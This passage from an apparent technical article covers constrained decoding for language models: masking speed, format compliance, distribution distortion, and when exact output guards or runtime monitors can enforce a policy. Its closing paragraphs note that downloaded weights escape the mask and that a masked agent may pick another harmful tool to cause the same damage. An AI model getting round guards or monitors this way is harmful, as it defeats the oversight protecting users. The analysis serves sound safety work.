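| Llama.cpp | 0.06 s | 29.1 ms |
| Outlines | 8.05 s | 46.6 ms |

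Guidance was faster than unconstrained generation because it skips running the model wherever the format allows only one continuation, such as the name of a required field.

Newer software takes less time to process formats that change with every request. XGrammar-2 compiles the formats for a set of tools in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than a second for XGrammar. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, total response times were at most 6% longer than without constraints. Very long lists of allowed values can still be slow to process. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) reports that the usual conversion to a DFA took 25 to 50 seconds for one such list, and proposes a specialized automaton instead.

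The mask improves formatting most in small models. In tests by Koo and colleagues, Gemma-2B followed a required format in 9% of its answers without the mask and in all of them with it. For Gemma-7B, the share rose from 65% to 100%.

Studies disagree on how constraints affect the accuracy of answers. Geng and colleagues tested two reasoning puzzles and a set of school mathematics problems. Constraints never lowered accuracy, and with Guidance it rose by about 3 percentage points on each task. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) cites three earlier papers in which constraints made models worse at some tasks, and proposes letting the model reason freely before the constraint applies. Geng and colleagues used a format with a field for reasoning before the answer, which may explain why they saw no loss. They also describe how a constraint could cause a wrong answer. If the format forbids commas,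 a model about to write "89,000" cannot write the comma. Having to continue in an unfamiliar way may lead it to write "890000" instead of the correct "89000".

### How masking distorts the model's distribution

Masking does not give the same distribution as generating freely and keeping only the allowed outputs. Alpay and Senturk show this with an example in which only *a* and *ba* are allowed. The model starts with *a* 60% of the time and with *b* 40% of the time. After *a*, it stops with probability 10%. After *b*, it has a 1% chance of continuing with *a* and then stopping. Masking therefore produces *a* 60% of the time and *ba* 40% of the time, while generating freely and discarding the disallowed outputs gives about 94% *a* and 6% *ba*.

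Both first tokens can lead to an allowed output, so the mask leaves their probabilities unchanged, even though the unmasked model almost always produces a forbidden output after b. The masked model therefore outputs ba 40% of the time. Without the mask, the model outputs a with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and ba with probability 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, so ba makes up only 0.004/0.064, or about 6%, of its allowed outputs.

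To correct this exactly, let h(y) be the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from y, ends with an allowed output. The software should choose the token t after y with probability

p(t | y) · h(yt) / h(y),

where p(t | y) is the model's own probability. In the example, this gives b a probability of 0.4 × 0.01/0.064, the correct 6%. For a real model, computing h means adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of continuations.

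The simplest alternative is to generate without a mask and start again whenever the output is not allowed. This gives the right distribution, but it would take about 16 attempts on average in the example and becomes impractical when allowed outputs are rare. Botta and colleagues consider a model that picks D binary digits at random when only the string of D zeros is allowed. Starting again after each failure takes D · 2^D model calls on average, while checking each digit as it is generated takes 2D.

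Botta and colleagues also try a compromise, in which the software erases the last few tokens when a trained checker predicts that the output can no longer become valid. This improved accuracy and diversity when a model wrote tests for Python code, but it provides no guarantee, because the checker can be wrong and the software stops erasing after a fixed number of corrections. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* instead uses automata to guide sampling towards the correct distribution.

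A developer who cares only about the guarantee can ignore the distortion, because it affects only how often the model gives each allowed output.

### Allowed outputs can still be wrong

Willard and Louf asked a version of GPT-2 for the year of Noam Chomsky's birth and allowed only four-digit years starting with 19. The model returned 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928. The format also ruled out answers such as "I don't know". Similarly, the date format above allows impossible dates such as 2026-02-31. A larger DFA could exclude these, but no DFA can check whether a possible date is the right answer to an arbitrary question. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores whether the values are correct separately from whether the output follows the schema.

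A mask that bans a list of strings has the opposite problem, because it misses paraphrases just as it misses respelled passwords.

### Which policies have an exact guard

A developer could also check finished outputs with any program, not only an automaton. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) study when such a program, called a guard, can be exact. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and lets every permitted one through.

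They prove that if a model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can tell for every string whether it is forbidden. If the policy is decidable, the guard can run that algorithm. Conversely, if we have an exact guard, we can decide whether a string w is forbidden by trying all prompts and all random choices until the model outputs w, then checking whether the guard blocks it.

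Any regular set of banned phrases has an exact guard because it is decidable, but some policies about meaning have none. Suppose the policy forbids programs that would delete a file when run. Given any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P without letting it touch any files and then deletes a file. The policy forbids this new program exactly when P halts, so an exact guard would solve the halting problem. Similarly, no exact guard can block all false statements of arithmetic and allow all true ones. For any undecidable policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

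These blocked outputs may be very rare in practice. For any fixed distribution of outputs, some finite set of strings has nearly all the probability. A guard that lets through only the permitted strings in this set never makes a dangerous mistake and seldom blocks anything useful. The theorem shows that such a guard exists but doesn't show how to find it.

Real models have a maximum output length, so the set of forbidden outputs is finite. Every finite set is decidable, so an exact guard always exists, even for a policy that is undecidable without the limit. But for such a policy, no algorithm can construct the correct guard for every length, because we could then decide whether any string is forbidden by building the guard for its length and running it. For a particular length, the guard may also be too large to build or too slow to run.

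A mask is harder to compute than a guard, because it requires determining whether an unfinished output can still become valid. This can be impossible even for a decidable policy. Suppose an allowed output consists of a program followed by a complete record of a run in which it halts. A guard can check the record line by line. But once the model has written the program, computing the mask requires determining whether any such record exists, which is the halting problem again. Even with a length limit, Botta and colleagues show that generating a valid output can be NP-hard when checking one is easy. For a DFA, step 3 of the algorithm determines in advance, for every state, whether the output can still become valid.

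Some policies about programs are undecidable in advance but easy to enforce while the program runs. Amer and colleagues point out that a monitor can watch a program and stop it just before it deletes a file. The monitor only has to compare the next action with a list of harmful actions, without predicting what the program will do. Someone must have written that list, and the monitor must see every action and be able to stop each one. Such a monitor does not help if the harm comes from text that a person reads.

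### What only an analysis of the network can answer

Without a mask, proving that a model always writes dates correctly would require an analyst to bound its computations over every possible prefix, which current methods cannot do for large models. A mask reduces the proof to a 14-state automaton, a short induction and correct software. The proof still holds if the model is trained further or run on different chips. If a new model has a different vocabulary, the developer repeats the lifting.

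But the guarantee holds only while the mask is applied. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's software, and a guarantee for these users would have to come from the weights. Analyzing the network could also show whether a mask is needed at all, whereas a log of how often the mask removed the model's preferred token covers only the prompts that users sent.

The choice among allowed outputs also depends on the network. If a mask stops an agent from naming one dangerous tool, the agent may name another that does the same damage. A developer who knows about the second tool can change the automaton to block that tool too. To prove that the agent never tries to cause the damage by any route, someone would have to define the damage exactly and analyze the network.
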